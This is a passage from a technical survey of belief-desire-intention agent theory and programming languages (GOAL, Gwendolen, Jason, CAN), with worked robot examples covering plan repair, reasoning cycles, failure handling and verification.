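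In Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent can choose only worlds it believes possible. If pain follows a dental filling in every world the agent believes possible, it therefore follows in every world the agent chooses. The theory avoids the conclusion that the agent intends to suffer only if the agent at some point stops believing that the filling will hurt. Rao and Georgeff object that a patient may never stop believing this.

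Their own solution requires a goal world inside every belief world, but allows additional goal worlds that match no belief world. In one of these, the filling might be painless. Since a goal must be true in all goal worlds, the filling is a goal and the pain is not. The patient still believes that the pain is coming, and can take a painkiller along. However, the agent then considers some of its own goal worlds impossible. A version of the problem also remains within the goals. An agent that intends the filling, and intends that if there is a filling there is pain, also intends the pain. Like most possible-worlds logics, this one makes the agent believe and intend every logical truth.

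### Singh's objections

In 1992, Singh raised three objections to Cohen and Levesque's theory. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, accepted all three and proposed repairs.

One of the objections resembles the weakness Rao and Georgeff found in their own theorem. Under Cohen and Levesque's assumptions, an agent can adopt a persistent goal and do nothing about it, and the goal will still come true as long as the agent never comes to believe it impossible and is never wrong about whether it has come true. Creel and colleagues add the assumption that agents do not put things off for ever, so an agent must eventually form an intention backed by a plan unless it comes to regard its goal as impossible. This removes the absurd result from the logic, but a programmer still has to ensure that the program satisfies the assumption.

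Singh also pointed out that an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because a persistent goal requires the agent to believe that it has not yet done the thing. Creel and colleagues reply that people intend actions for their outcomes. A lumberjack's second stroke is meant to make a deeper cut than the first, so it serves a different intention. GOAL programmers face a similar problem, since a robot that believes "waypoint 4 measured" cannot adopt that as a goal when it needs a second reading. They can solve it in much the same way by naming the reading, as in "waypoint 4 measured at noon".

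Creel and colleagues answer the remaining objection, that an agent with two intentions must know in advance how to interleave all their steps, by distinguishing weak intentions from strong ones. A weak intention is a commitment to bring something about, with or without a complete plan. A strong intention is one for which the agent believes it has a plan that will work now. An agent can hold many weak intentions and fill in the steps later. BDI programs also work this way. The cleaning robot above, for example, committed to `goto` before it had a route.

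### Do the programs follow the theory?

A more serious criticism is that agent programs do not behave as these logics prescribe. Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, illustrated this with a thirsty agent that goes to a shop to buy a can of soda. The soda has sold out, but the shop has bottled water. An AgentSpeak agent may drop the whole intention, including its goal of quenching its thirst, because it cannot take the next step. An agent in CAN, or in its extension CANPLAN, may wait indefinitely for a delivery of soda. A sensible agent would give up on the soda and buy the water.

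In Sardina and Padgham's language CANPLAN2, the construct Goal(φ_s, !e, φ_f) represents a goal to bring about φ_s using the plans for event *e*, which fails if φ_f becomes true. An agent abandons a blocked plan only if it has an alternative that it can start now. At the end of every reasoning cycle, it drops each goal whose success or failure condition it believes to be true. Sardina and Padgham call an agent single-minded if it keeps no declarative goal that it believes achieved or failed, and they proved that an agent that starts out single-minded stays so however its environment behaves.

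This is a theorem about programs, but "single-minded" is weaker here than in Rao and Georgeff's logic. The agent regards a goal as impossible only when it believes φ_f, a condition written by the programmer. If the programmer allowed for a sealed door but not a flooded corridor, the robot may keep pursuing its goal when the corridor floods. The definition also does not cover purely procedural goals, because the program does not record what they are meant to achieve.

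Two of GOAL's designers, Hindriks and van der Hoek, proved that the logic for verifying GOAL programs can be embedded in Cohen and Levesque's logic, so a fragment of that logic can be used to prove properties of GOAL agents. The charge of a gap therefore holds for only some languages, though even GOAL matches only a fragment of the theory.

### Conflicting goals

Rao and Georgeff require an agent's goals to be consistent, but in GOAL an agent with the goal *p* can also adopt the goal "not *p*", because it might achieve one and then the other. De Boer and colleagues leave the order to the program, which may achieve neither. For example, a robot in the middle of a five-cell corridor might want to be both at the charger at one end and at waypoint 4 at the other. One rule moves it a cell towards the charger while being there is a goal, and another does the same for the waypoint. GOAL guarantees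 that neither rule is passed over for ever, but the two may alternate, so that the robot moves back and forth between two cells without reaching either end. Giving the charger priority in the guard of the second rule would prevent this, as would suspending one of the goals.

An agent's intentions can also prevent it from adopting conflicting ones. In the theory of Creel and colleagues, an agent that intends *b*, and always believes that doing *a* would permanently rule out *b*, cannot intend to do *a* and then *b*. CANPLAN2 does not check for such conflicts, but Sardina and Padgham suggest that its rule for adopting goals could be extended to reject any that conflict with existing commitments.

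### Reconsidering too often or too seldom

The commitment rules specify when an agent may drop an intention, but not how often it should stop to reconsider one. Rao and Georgeff left that question for later work. Experimenters studied this question in Tileworld, a simulation in which a robot pushes tiles into holes that appear and disappear. *Introducing the Tileworld* presented the simulation as a way to vary both the agent and the environment, on the hypothesis that the best strategy depends largely on the environment.

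*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish the current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. An agent's performance depended on how often it reconsidered, how fast the world changed, how much information the agent had and how likely its actions were to work.

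The rate of change matters because it determines whether frequent checks save time. Suppose a drive to a waypoint takes 20 steps, and each check that the trip is still worthwhile takes half as long as a step. A cautious robot that checks after every step adds the time of 10 steps to a completed trip. A bold robot never checks, but if the waypoint closes when it is halfway there, it wastes the remaining 10 steps. If closures always come halfway, the cautious robot loses less time on average only when they affect more than two trips in three. If each check took a tenth as long, the threshold would fall to about one trip in ten.

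CANPLAN2 can check its goals in every cycle because it only has to test whether the agent believes φ_s or φ_f. Neither condition covers whether another goal has become more worthwhile, and deciding that takes longer because the agent has to compare alternatives.

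## The capability base and the plan library: what the agent can do and how

An agent that has committed to measuring waypoint 4 still has to get the robot there. The capability base describes the actions the agent can take, such as driving from one waypoint to another. The plan library holds the instructions for combining these actions.

### Capabilities as changes of belief

A capability is an action with a precondition, which determines when the agent can perform it, and an effect on the agent's beliefs. In GOAL, as de Boer and colleagues define it, a function T maps a capability *a* and the belief base Σ to a new belief base T(*a*, Σ). T is a partial function, so T(*a*, Σ) may be undefined, in which case the agent cannot perform *a* with the beliefs in Σ.

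GOAL agents drop any goal they believe achieved, so a capability can also change the goal base Γ. The full rule is

⟨Σ, Γ⟩ → ⟨T(*a*, Σ), Γ \ {ψ in Γ : ψ follows from T(*a*, Σ)}⟩

The agent updates its beliefs, then removes every goal that follows from the new ones.

De Boer and colleagues illustrate the language with an agent that buys two books online, one by Dennett and one by Bratman. It can go to a web page, search for a book, put a book in the cart and pay. Paying is available only if the cart contains a book and the agent is on the cart page. Let *d* be "Dennett's book bought" and *b* be "Bratman's book bought", and suppose that only Dennett's book is in the cart. Leaving out weaker goals such as "*d* or *b*", the sets are:

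| | Before paying | After paying |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs Σ | {Dennett in cart, on cart page} | {*d*, on shop's main page} |
| Goals Γ | {*d* and *b*, *d*, *b*} | {*d* and *b*, *b*} |

The agent drops the goal *d* because *d* follows from its new beliefs. It keeps the goal "*d* and *b*" because it does not yet believe *b*. On any other page, T(pay, Σ) would have been undefined, and an attempt to pay would have changed nothing.

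Buying Bratman's book will achieve "*d* and *b*" only if the agent still believes *d* at that point. The description of a capability must therefore also specify what the action leaves unchanged. De Boer and colleagues do this with "frame axioms". Under one of these, searching for a book does not remove the belief that a book is in the cart.

GOAL uses conditional actions, separate from the capabilities themselves, to specify when using a capability would be a good idea. A conditional action, written φ → do(*a*), permits *a* when the agent's beliefs and goals satisfy φ and T(*a*, Σ) has a value. Two of the shopping agent's conditional actions apply on the cart page, where it may pay or go back to look for the other book. The program does not specify which to choose, so the agent may buy the books together or separately.

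T gives the beliefs the agent will have, and nothing in the definition refers to the shop. If the shop declined the payment, an agent that relied on T alone would believe it owned the book and drop the goal.

### One store under several names

In *Plan Library Reconfigurability in BDI Agents*, Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher (2019) distinguish capabilities from plain actions. In Jason and the usual form of Gwendolen, an action in a plan is only a name. The code that connects the agent to its environment handles any conditions and effects, and the agent cannot inspect them. GOAL and 3APL have capabilities with explicit conditions and effects, while 2APL, a successor of 3APL, has them only for actions that update beliefs. Cardoso and colleagues added them to Gwendolen in this form:

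```
{at(waypoint1)} moveW1W2 {-at(waypoint1), +at(waypoint2)}
```

The precondition comes before the name and the effect after it. The effect must explicitly delete the old position, or the agent would believe it was in two places.

The languages also use these descriptions differently. Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues explain in *Adaptive Cognitive Agents* that many languages check the precondition before acting and then write the effect into the belief base without consulting the sensors. Gwendolen does neither, but waits until the action has finished and then compares the agent's beliefs with the stated effect to judge whether the action succeeded.

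An agent can run without a separate capability base. The toolkit of Dennis and colleagues formally defines an agent with a plan library but no store of capabilities. To run GOAL programs, they turned each capability into a plan whose guard is the precondition and whose body performs the action and updates the beliefs. Separate descriptions of capabilities become useful when the agent must reason about its actions, for instance to find a substitute for one that no longer works.

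"Capability" and "action description" mean the same thing, and the corresponding term in automated planning is "operator". "Function base" is not an established term in this literature, but it can refer to the capability base if each function comes with its precondition and effect. Without these, a list of functions that the program may call gives the agent no more information than Jason's action names do.

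### Plans and the gaps between them

Stringer and colleagues program a robot to patrol waypoints 0 to 3 with four Gwendolen plans, one for each leg of the route. This is the plan for the first leg:

```
+!at(1) : {B at(0)} <- move(0,1), +!at(2);
```

The trigger is a new goal to reach waypoint 1, and the guard is the belief that the robot is at waypoint 0. The body drives the robot to waypoint 1 and adopts the goal of reaching waypoint 2, which triggers the plan for the next leg. The last of the four plans brings the robot back to waypoint 0 and sets the goal of reaching waypoint 1 again. A robot that starts at waypoint 0 with the goal of reaching waypoint 1 will therefore circle the waypoints indefinitely.

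A plan's guard resembles a capability's precondition, but it specifies when the programmer wants the plan used, whereas a precondition, such as that of `move(0,1)`, specifies where the action works. Plans seldom have a stated effect, but Cardoso and colleagues add one to record what the plan is for. In their example, a Mars rover drives to a rock, takes a sample, drives on and transmits the data. The plan's stated effect is "data transmitted". It leaves out the rover's final position because any place from which the rover can transmit would do.

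A plan is valid if each capability's precondition holds when the plan reaches that capability, assuming that only the plan changes the world. A programmer's plan may fail this test because the programmer did not derive it from the capability descriptions.

Agent languages have mostly relied on ready-made plans to save computation, as Meneguzzi and de Silva (2013) note in their survey *Planning in BDI agents*. The agent selects a plan from a fixed library instead of constructing one. Stringer and colleagues add that fixed plans are easier to verify. For example, the patrol program contains four moves that can run in only one order, so anyone checking it knows in advance what the robot may try.

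A plan library covers only the situations its author foresaw. Xu, Bauters and colleagues argue in *A Framework for Plan Library Evolution in BDI Agent Systems* that a fixed library cannot adapt to a fast-changing and uncertain environment. Suppose an obstacle lies between waypoints 0 and 1, and the navigation software steers round it and ends up at waypoint 3. The agent now adopts the goal of reaching waypoint 2, but its only plan for that goal requires the belief that it is at waypoint 1. No plan applies, even if the robot could drive straight from 3 to 2. How the agent responds depends on the language's reasoning cycle.

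### Actions that take time and actions that wear out

An action such as driving between waypoints may take minutes. According to *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020), most BDI languages either halt the whole agent until an action finishes or leave the programmer to track the action's progress. A halted agent cannot react to a low battery. Gwendolen can suspend a single intention until the agent acquires a certain belief. The agent can do other things in the meantime, but the intention stays suspended if the agent never acquires that belief.

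The 2020 paper sets out a research programme to deal with this, building on Dennis and Fisher's proposal to give each action explicit conditions for success, failure and abortion. The agent suspends the goal while the action runs and watches for any of these conditions. For example, a drive could count as failed if it exceeded a time or energy limit. An action starts out as "functional", becomes "suspect" when it begins to fail, and is "deprecated" only after repeated failures.

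The monitoring algorithm in that paper compares the actual effect with the expected one while the action is still active, and reports a failure at the first mismatch. Implemented as written, it would report every drive action as failed before the robot arrived. The later implementation avoids this by comparing the effects only once the action has finished.

#### Replacing the faulty action

Cardoso and colleagues had already shown how to repair the plans, assuming that something else detects the fault. Their program removes the faulty capability from the list and passes the remaining capabilities to a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a given state to a desired one. The sequence it finds replaces the faulty action in every plan that used it.

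Cardoso and colleagues tested plan repair on a rover with five waypoints, six two-way routes and plans for three missions. When the route from waypoint 1 to waypoint 2 failed, the planner replaced it with a detour through waypoint 3, and the program patched all three plans. One patched plan was wasteful. It had originally gone from waypoint 3 to 1 to 2, so the patch sent the rover from 3 to 1, back to 3, and then to 2, when it could have driven from 3 to 2 directly. The researchers had chosen a planner for its speed, and they suggest using an optimal one when the rover has time. Even an optimal planner would keep the wasted trip if it planned only the route from 1 to 2.

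#### Learning what the action does now

*Adaptive Cognitive Agents* adds fault detection and keeps a faulty action in use by learning its new effect. The agent records its recent actions in a fixed-length log. When an action's failures reach a set threshold, the agent takes the failed entries, gives later ones more weight, and adds up the weights for each outcome. One of the worked examples uses a threshold of four.

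| Result of `move(0,1)` | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Robot at waypoint 1 | success | none |
| Robot at waypoint 3 | failure | 1 |
| Robot at waypoint 3 | failure | 2 |
| Robot still at waypoint 0 | failure | 3 |
| Robot still at waypoint 0 | failure | 4 |

"At waypoint 3" scores 1 + 2 = 3 and "no change" scores 3 + 4 = 7, so the agent's new description of the action lists no effect. If all four failures had ended at waypoint 3, the agent would have recorded "at waypoint 3" as the effect. The planner could then replace `move(0,1)` with `move(0,1), move(3,1)`, using the faulty action to reach waypoint 3.

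Stringer and colleagues tested the system on a simulated patrol of five waypoints. The capability base always contained the four moves in the patrol plan, and it included each other move with a fixed probability. In every run, `move(0,1)` took the robot to waypoint 2. The middle row below shows how many of ten runs ended with a patched plan.

| Chance of each extra move | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
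|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs patched, of 10 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected if a patch is found whenever one exists | 2.7 | 4.9 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |

From waypoint 2 the robot can always go on to 3 and 4, so a patch exists exactly when at least one direct move from 2, 3 or 4 to waypoint 1 is available. If the extra moves cover every pair of waypoints and are independent, a patch exists with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³, where *p* is the chance that each move is available. The counts in the bottom row are close to these values, so they mainly measure how well connected the map was. Learning was easy here because the faulty action always had the same result.

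Stringer (2025), in *Adaptable Beliefs-Desires-Intentions Reasoning*, combined this system with a formal semantics for actions that take time. In simulations of waypoint maps and a hallway, on average 55% more agents completed their missions after failures in every available action.

All of this depends on accurate perception. If the position estimate drifts, the agent may "repair" a move that still works. The 2020 paper also warns that the approach may not suit systems such as drones, for which learning from failure is unsafe, and recommends a controlled stop for them. Stringer and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown how often a real robot could make up for a worn part by combining its remaining actions.

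### What must be verified again

Cardoso and colleagues call a replacement rational if the new plan still achieves the stated effect whenever the old plan's precondition holds. A rational replacement can still violate requirements about what happens along the way. Suppose a model checker has shown that the rover never intends to drive to a waypoint it believes is hot, and suppose the rover believes waypoint 3 is hot. The detour through waypoint 3 is a rational replacement, but it violates the requirement unless the descriptions of the moves rule out hot waypoints.

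A patch can also disrupt a later step in the plan. The planner in *Adaptive Cognitive Agents* is given only the precondition and effect of the failed action, not the rest of the plan. If a detour led through a puddle and the next action required dry wheels, the planner would not detect the conflict. Stringer and colleagues suggest analysing the whole plan to identify which effects later steps need and which would disrupt them.

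Even unchanged plans may need to be verified again. If the original verification used an environment model in which `move(0,1)` ends at waypoint 1, its results do not cover a robot that now ends up at waypoint 3.

Stringer and colleagues therefore assumed in 2020 that the agent must be verified again after any change to its plans, and hoped to find conditions under which a partial check would be enough. The main obstacle is that Agent Java PathFinder is slow. Cardoso and colleagues proposed running it while the robot is idle, such as at night for a solar-powered rover. Neither team carried out such a check on a patched plan.

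The alternative is to verify all possible patches in advance. The model checker would treat each action in a plan as a sequence of up to *l* unknown actions, any of which might have any outcome. If each unknown action could leave the robot at any of five waypoints, a sequence of three would give 5³ = 125 combinations of outcomes for a single plan step. Many of these could never occur, yet the programmer would have to write plans to handle them before the check could succeed.

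### Plans made by planners

A planner can also supply whole plans. *Real-Time BDI Agents* (2022) describes an agent that has a plan for selecting and delivering a resource but no plan for one of its sub-goals. The agent calls a planner, carries out the resulting plan and stores it for reuse. The simulator built for the paper could call the planner only for main goals, so planning for sub-goals remained future work.

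Other designs revise a plan while it is running. In *Implementing BDI Continual Temporal Planning for Robotic Agents* (2023), the robot starts on the most immediate steps before the plan is complete, and the system forecasts failures and revises the plan. In *CAMP-BDI* (White, Tate and Rovatsos, 2015), agents reason about their own capabilities and change a plan at risk of failing before it does. These methods fill gaps in the plan library, but they also produce plans that no one could have checked before the mission.

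### Plans derived from a logic of strategies

Léveillé (2025) instead generates all the plans beforehand, in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*. ATL extends temporal logic to groups of agents. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ means that the agents in group A have a strategy that eventually makes φ true, whatever the agents outside the group do. A model checker that finds the formula true can return such a strategy, and Léveillé's tool, ATLantis, turns it into a plan for Jason.

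ATLantis does this for every state of knowledge the agent might be in. Each plan's guard lists the values the agent still considers possible for each variable in the environment. At run time, the agent only has to find the plan whose guard matches its knowledge, so it avoids a slow call to the model checker after each new percept.

Léveillé tried ATLantis on a small game in which two agents on a grid of four rows and three columns must meet at a treasure and mine it together. Each can mine only once, and neither knows at the start where it or its partner is. ATLantis produced 11,025 plans for one agent. This number follows from the guards. The row can take four values, which form 15 non-empty sets, and the column can take three, which form 7. With a row and a column for each agent, there are 15 × 7 × 15 × 7 = 11,025 combinations.

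Generating the plans took just under five minutes, but the number of plans grows very fast with the size of the grid. A ten-by-ten grid would need 1,023⁴ plans, about a trillion. Léveillé has not tested the tool on anything larger than the game.

From the starting position he describes, the agents found each other and mined the treasure. Whenever an agent's beliefs changed, it dropped all its intentions, chose a new plan and carried out only the first step. At one point an agent tried to move off the edge of the grid and stayed where it was. The model checker returns any strategy that works, not necessarily a short one.

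The tool also has limits that matter beyond games. It assumes that actions have fixed outcomes and that the model of the environment is correct. It can represent only one agent's uncertainty at a time and treats the others as fully informed.

Its treatment of uncertainty also weakens the guarantee. Suppose an agent wants a lamp to be off but cannot see it. The agent can press the switch, which works if the lamp is on, or leave it alone, which works if the lamp is off. By Léveillé's definition, the goal is attainable because each possible state has a strategy that works, and either action counts as valid. The agent can therefore follow a valid strategy and still fail, for example by leaving the switch alone when the lamp is on.

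## The reasoning cycle, step by step

A reasoning cycle is the loop in which an agent's interpreter takes in percepts, selects an intention, finds a plan for it and carries out a step. Its details determine, for example, what happens to the patrol robot that ended up at waypoint 3 with no applicable plan. In outline, the cycle has seven stages.

| Stage | Takes in | Produces | Choice left open |
|---|---|---|---|
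| 1. Perceive | Sensor software, incoming messages | Current percepts and messages | None |
| 2. Update beliefs | Belief base, percepts | New belief base | None |
| 3. Create events | Changes in belief, messages | An event for each | None |
| 4. Select an intention | All intentions that are not suspended | The current intention | Which intention |
| 5. Find applicable plans | Its latest event, the plan library, beliefs and goals | The plans whose trigger and guard fit | None |
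| 6. Choose a plan | The applicable plans | The intention, with the plan's steps on top | Which plan |
| 7. Execute one step | The top step | An action, a changed belief or a new goal | None |

After stage 7 the interpreter goes back to stage 1. *Gwendolen Semantics* (Dennis, 2017) gives exact rules for each stage in Gwendolen. There, the loop starts at stage 4, and perception comes after the agent executes a step. Gwendolen stores each event as a new intention with no plan yet, so selecting an intention also selects the event the agent handles. If the current intention already has a next step, stages 5 and 6 leave it unchanged.

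By default, Gwendolen selects the newest intention that is not suspended and the first applicable plan in the library. A programmer can replace both rules. When several values would satisfy a guard, Gwendolen takes the first one it finds, and it lists beliefs in alphabetical order. The place a robot visits first can therefore depend on the places' names.

The rules also affect how quickly an agent reacts. In the 2017 version, perception queues an intention to change the belief base rather than changing it directly. With a plan like the Scout Mini's, the agent would receive "too close" at the end of one cycle, believe it in the next, and send the stop order in the one after that at the earliest. Dennis notes that one variant of the language updates the belief base immediately.

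### A robot searching rubble

The rescue robot in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* looks for survivors on a grid of squares, and detects a human only in its own square. Its goal, `leave`, is to reach a state in which it believes it can leave the area. The Gwendolen program has five plans for this goal:

- If the robot has no recorded position, it picks an unchecked square, records itself as being there and drives there.
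- If it does not believe there is a human in its square, and other squares are unchecked, it records its square as empty and moves on to another.
- If it does not believe there is a human in its square, and no other square is unchecked, it records its square as empty and deletes its position.
- If it believes there is a human in its square, it records "found".
- If it believes every square is empty, it records "leave".

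A sixth plan reacts to the belief "found" by sending the position to a second robot, which lifts rubble, and then recording "leave".

The researchers used a grid of nine squares, but two are enough to follow the cycle. Suppose the human is in square 1. The robot has already recorded that it is in square 1 too, but its next step is to drive there. Under Gwendolen's default rules, the next five cycles are as follows, with the goal `leave` unachieved throughout.

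| Cycle | What the agent does | Beliefs afterwards | Next step for `leave` | Other intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | at 1 | drive to square 1 | none |
| 1 | Drives to square 1, where the sensors report a human | at 1 | commit to `leave` again | add "human at 1" |
| 2 | Adds "human at 1" | at 1, human at 1 | commit to `leave` again | respond to the new belief |
| 3 | Finds no plan for the new belief and discards the event | at 1, human at 1 | commit to `leave` again | none |
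| 4 | Commits to `leave` | at 1, human at 1 | find a plan | none |
| 5 | Chooses the fourth plan and adds "found" | at 1, human at 1, found | commit to `leave` again | respond to "found" |

The intention keeps returning to `leave` because Gwendolen rechecks an achievement goal when a plan for it runs out of steps. If the agent still does not believe the goal has been achieved, it looks for another plan. Here the belief "found" triggers the sixth plan, which calls the lifting robot and achieves the goal.

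### The same program under another selection rule

A programmer might reasonably prefer the agent to finish one job before starting another, and so make it select the oldest intention first. Cycle 1 is unchanged, but in cycle 2 the interpreter returns to `leave` while the report of the human waits in the queue. In cycle 3 the agent does not yet believe there is a human in square 1, so the second plan applies and the robot records the square as empty. It drives to square 2 in cycle 6, records that square as empty in cycle 8, and concludes in cycle 11 that it can leave, with the report of the human still in the queue.

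Both runs used the same program, and only one plan was applicable each time the agent needed one, so the order of intentions alone decided whether the robot called for help. Results from checking the program under one rule for selecting intentions therefore may not hold under another. Both runs still satisfy the requirement that the robot believes it can leave only if it believes it has found a human or that the area is empty.

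The default rule does not protect against a slow sensor either. If the report first arrives at the end of cycle 3, the robot has already recorded square 1 as empty. This happens because the guard uses weak negation, as in the hot waypoint example.

AgentSpeak leaves three choices open in its reasoning cycle, according to *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011). The interpreter selects an event, then a plan to handle it, then an intention to execute, which may not be the one that contains the new plan. A plan for an external event starts a new intention. A plan for a sub-goal goes on top of the intention that needs it, and that intention cannot run until the interpreter has found the plan.

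The programmer supplies all three selection functions. An AgentSpeak program without them does not determine what the agent will do, so anyone verifying it has to either specify the functions or check every selection they could return.

### Two intentions that interfere

Two plans that are each correct on their own can fail when the agent alternates between them. Suppose an inspection robot has one intention to drive to waypoint 4 and measure the radiation, and another to drive to the charger and dock. Only two of the six ways to interleave these four steps work, those in which the robot finishes one intention before starting the other.

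| Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|
| drive to 4, measure, drive to charger, dock | Correct |
| drive to charger, dock, drive to 4, measure | Correct |
| drive to 4, drive to charger, measure, dock | Measures at the charger |
| drive to 4, drive to charger, dock, measure | Measures at the charger |
| drive to charger, drive to 4, measure, dock | Tries to dock at waypoint 4 |
| drive to charger, drive to 4, dock, measure | Tries to dock at waypoint 4 |

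Gwendolen's default rule produces the fourth order if the battery runs low just as the robot reaches the waypoint. The newer intention takes the robot to the charger, and the older one then resumes with "measure". If the program records that reading under waypoint 4, the agent may come to believe that a hot waypoint is safe, and even the cautious guard `~hot(w4)` would then let the robot enter.

Gwendolen lets a plan lock its intention, so the interpreter must keep selecting that intention until the plan unlocks it. Locking the measurement plan would prevent the false reading, but the robot would not respond to its battery while the lock held. A less drastic remedy is to give "measure" the precondition "at waypoint 4". The measurement would then fail at the charger instead of producing a false reading.

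Izzo and colleagues criticise Jason for handling only one event per cycle and for providing no elaborate selection functions. Their language LISA runs all triggered plans at the same time in separate threads, so the agent no longer has to choose an event or intention and is easier to model for verification. The two plans still conflict, because both drive orders could now reach the wheels together. According to *On the external concurrency of current BDI frameworks for MAS* (2024), discussions of concurrency in BDI systems usually cover interleaved intentions and rarely truly parallel ones.

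### When a step fails

A step can fail because its precondition does not hold or because the action goes wrong. The agent's response depends on the programming language.

*Modelling and Verifying BDI Agents with Bigraphs* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2022) uses a conference trip as an example. The agent has one plan for driving and another for flying, and both are applicable at the start. It owns a car and the venue is within driving distance, but it has no belief that the car works, which is the precondition for starting it. If the agent chooses to drive, the first step therefore fails.

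A CAN agent then tries the flight. When CAN selects a plan, it keeps the alternatives using the construct P₁ ▷ P₂, which means "run P₁, and if it fails, run P₂". The flight plan books a ticket and then sets the sub-goal of getting on board, for which there is only one plan. If that plan fails, the sub-goal fails, and so does the flight plan. The agent has already tried the car plan, so the goal of travelling to the conference fails too. If that goal were itself a step in a larger plan, the agent would next look for an alternative to the larger plan.

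Jason has no automatic fallback when a plan fails. Bordini and Hübner, in *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak*, explain that when a plan for a goal `!travel` fails, Jason creates the event `-!travel`, which can trigger a contingency plan. If the programmer has not written one, or if it also fails, the agent drops the whole intention, including any larger goal that the trip was meant to serve.

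The simplest contingency plan is to adopt the goal again, but this can produce an endless loop. The agent still owns a car and the venue is still within driving distance, so an agent that always takes the first applicable plan will choose the car each time. To prevent this, the programmer has to record that the car failed and test for that in the guard.

Jason lets the programmer specify how to clean up after a failed plan, since abandoning a plan does not undo the actions already taken. If boarding fails after the ticket has been booked, a Jason contingency plan can cancel the ticket before trying something else, whereas CAN's ▷ goes straight to the next plan. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge used plan patterns built on this failure mechanism to define several types of declarative goal in Jason.

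In Gwendolen, a failed action or a lack of applicable plans creates a "problem goal" event, and the programmer can write a plan to handle it. If there is no such plan, the agent keeps the goal and looks for an applicable plan again in later cycles.

The question does not arise in GOAL, as de Boer and colleagues define it, because the agent keeps no stack of half-finished plans. In each cycle the agent checks its conditional actions against its current beliefs and goals and performs one that they permit. If an action fails, the goal remains and the agent chooses again in the next cycle. A GOAL robot would not measure at the charger if the condition for measuring included being at waypoint 4, but it could still switch back and forth between two goals.

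The languages therefore treat the patrol robot stranded at waypoint 3 quite differently.

| Language | What happens if the programmer has made no special provision |
|---|---|
| Jason | The agent drops the patrol |
| CAN | The goal fails, then the plan that contains it; a declarative goal stays until its success or failure condition holds |
| Gwendolen | The agent keeps the goal and goes on looking for a plan |
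| GOAL | The agent keeps the goal and performs any action that its rules permit |

None of these defaults notifies the operator. The Gwendolen robot could stand at waypoint 3 indefinitely, and someone watching it could not tell whether it was waiting for a plan or had dropped its goal.

### Putting reactions inside goal plans

Plans triggered by a belief, such as the Scout Mini's, have no goal. In *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026) regard this as a flaw in the usual design. A robot that drives to the charger when its battery is low does so to keep the battery above some level, but only the programmer knows that. The researchers had already published a short version of their remedy in 2020.

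In their model, every plan in the library serves a goal. Besides its ordinary steps, a plan can contain sub-plans, rules for reacting to changes in belief, and a goal condition that specifies when the goal counts as achieved. The reasoning cycle changes in three ways:

- Each cycle begins by dropping any goal whose condition the agent believes to be true. The interpreter checks each intention from the bottom up, because dropping a goal near the bottom also removes everything above it.
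- The interpreter offers each change in belief to every current intention. If an intention contains a suitable rule, the steps of that rule go in front of its remaining steps.
- A reaction is available only while the agent is pursuing a goal whose plan contains it.

The agent's data now show which goal a reaction serves, which could help anyone checking why the agent acted. However, the model does not prevent harmful orderings. If the plan for measuring waypoint 4 contained the rule "battery low: drive to the charger and dock", those steps would run first and the agent would again take the measurement at the charger. The programmer can at least see the rule and the measurement together, and add a step to drive back. If two intentions contained the rule, it would trigger in both.

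Safety reactions need particular care. The Scout Mini's agent reacts to an obstacle at any time, because the plan for doing so does not depend on a goal. In the new model, the programmer would have to put the reaction inside a plan for a goal such as "keep clear of obstacles" and ensure that the agent never drops that goal.

The published pseudocode also needs correcting before anyone implements it. Its update procedure deletes every belief missing from the current percepts, including the agent's initial beliefs and any it had added itself.

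Bordini and colleagues added the model to Jason and to ASTRA, another language based on AgentSpeak. They tested both on a bidding protocol in which one agent announces a task, eleven others bid or refuse, and the announcing agent awards the contract. In the Jason version, the announcing agent waits until everyone has answered or four seconds have passed. As the researchers ran more of these negotiations at the same time, running time in the extended Jason grew in proportion to the number of negotiations, and was shorter than in standard Jason.

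They give two reasons for the difference. The standard program wasted time considering its plans for bids before it had finished announcing the task, and it had to search all its intentions to avoid awarding a contract twice. Both reasons depend partly on how they wrote the standard program, and they accept that the gain may be specific to this application. The extended ASTRA also outperformed the original. That comparison is more informative about the model, because the two ASTRA programs were almost identical except for where the plans were placed.

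## How much of an agent's behaviour testing can cover

The robot with one intention to measure waypoint 4 and another to recharge had only four steps to carry out, but a tester would have to try them in six different orders. Alternative plans, sub-goals and recovery from failure greatly multiply the possibilities, and Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) calculated by how much in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*.

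### Counting the paths through a small program

Their calculation uses a goal-plan tree, which *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) describes as a standard abstraction of many BDI platforms. A goal's children in the tree are the plans that could achieve it, and only one of them has to succeed. A plan's children are its actions and sub-goals, which all have to succeed.

Suppose an inspection robot has two plans for surveying waypoint 4, one that approaches from the north and one from the south. Each has five steps, of which the two in italics are sub-goals:

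announce the trip → *reach the waypoint* → lower the sensor arm → *get a reading* → raise the arm

The robot can reach the waypoint by the left or the right aisle, and get a reading with the main or the spare detector. Each of these options is a plan with one action. The whole tree has five goals, ten plans and fourteen actions.

A path lists the actions the agent attempts, in order, and whether each succeeds. If nothing fails, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, one for each combination of approach, aisle and detector. If actions can fail, the number depends on whether the agent gives up at the first failure or recovers by trying the remaining plans for the same goal, as in CAN.

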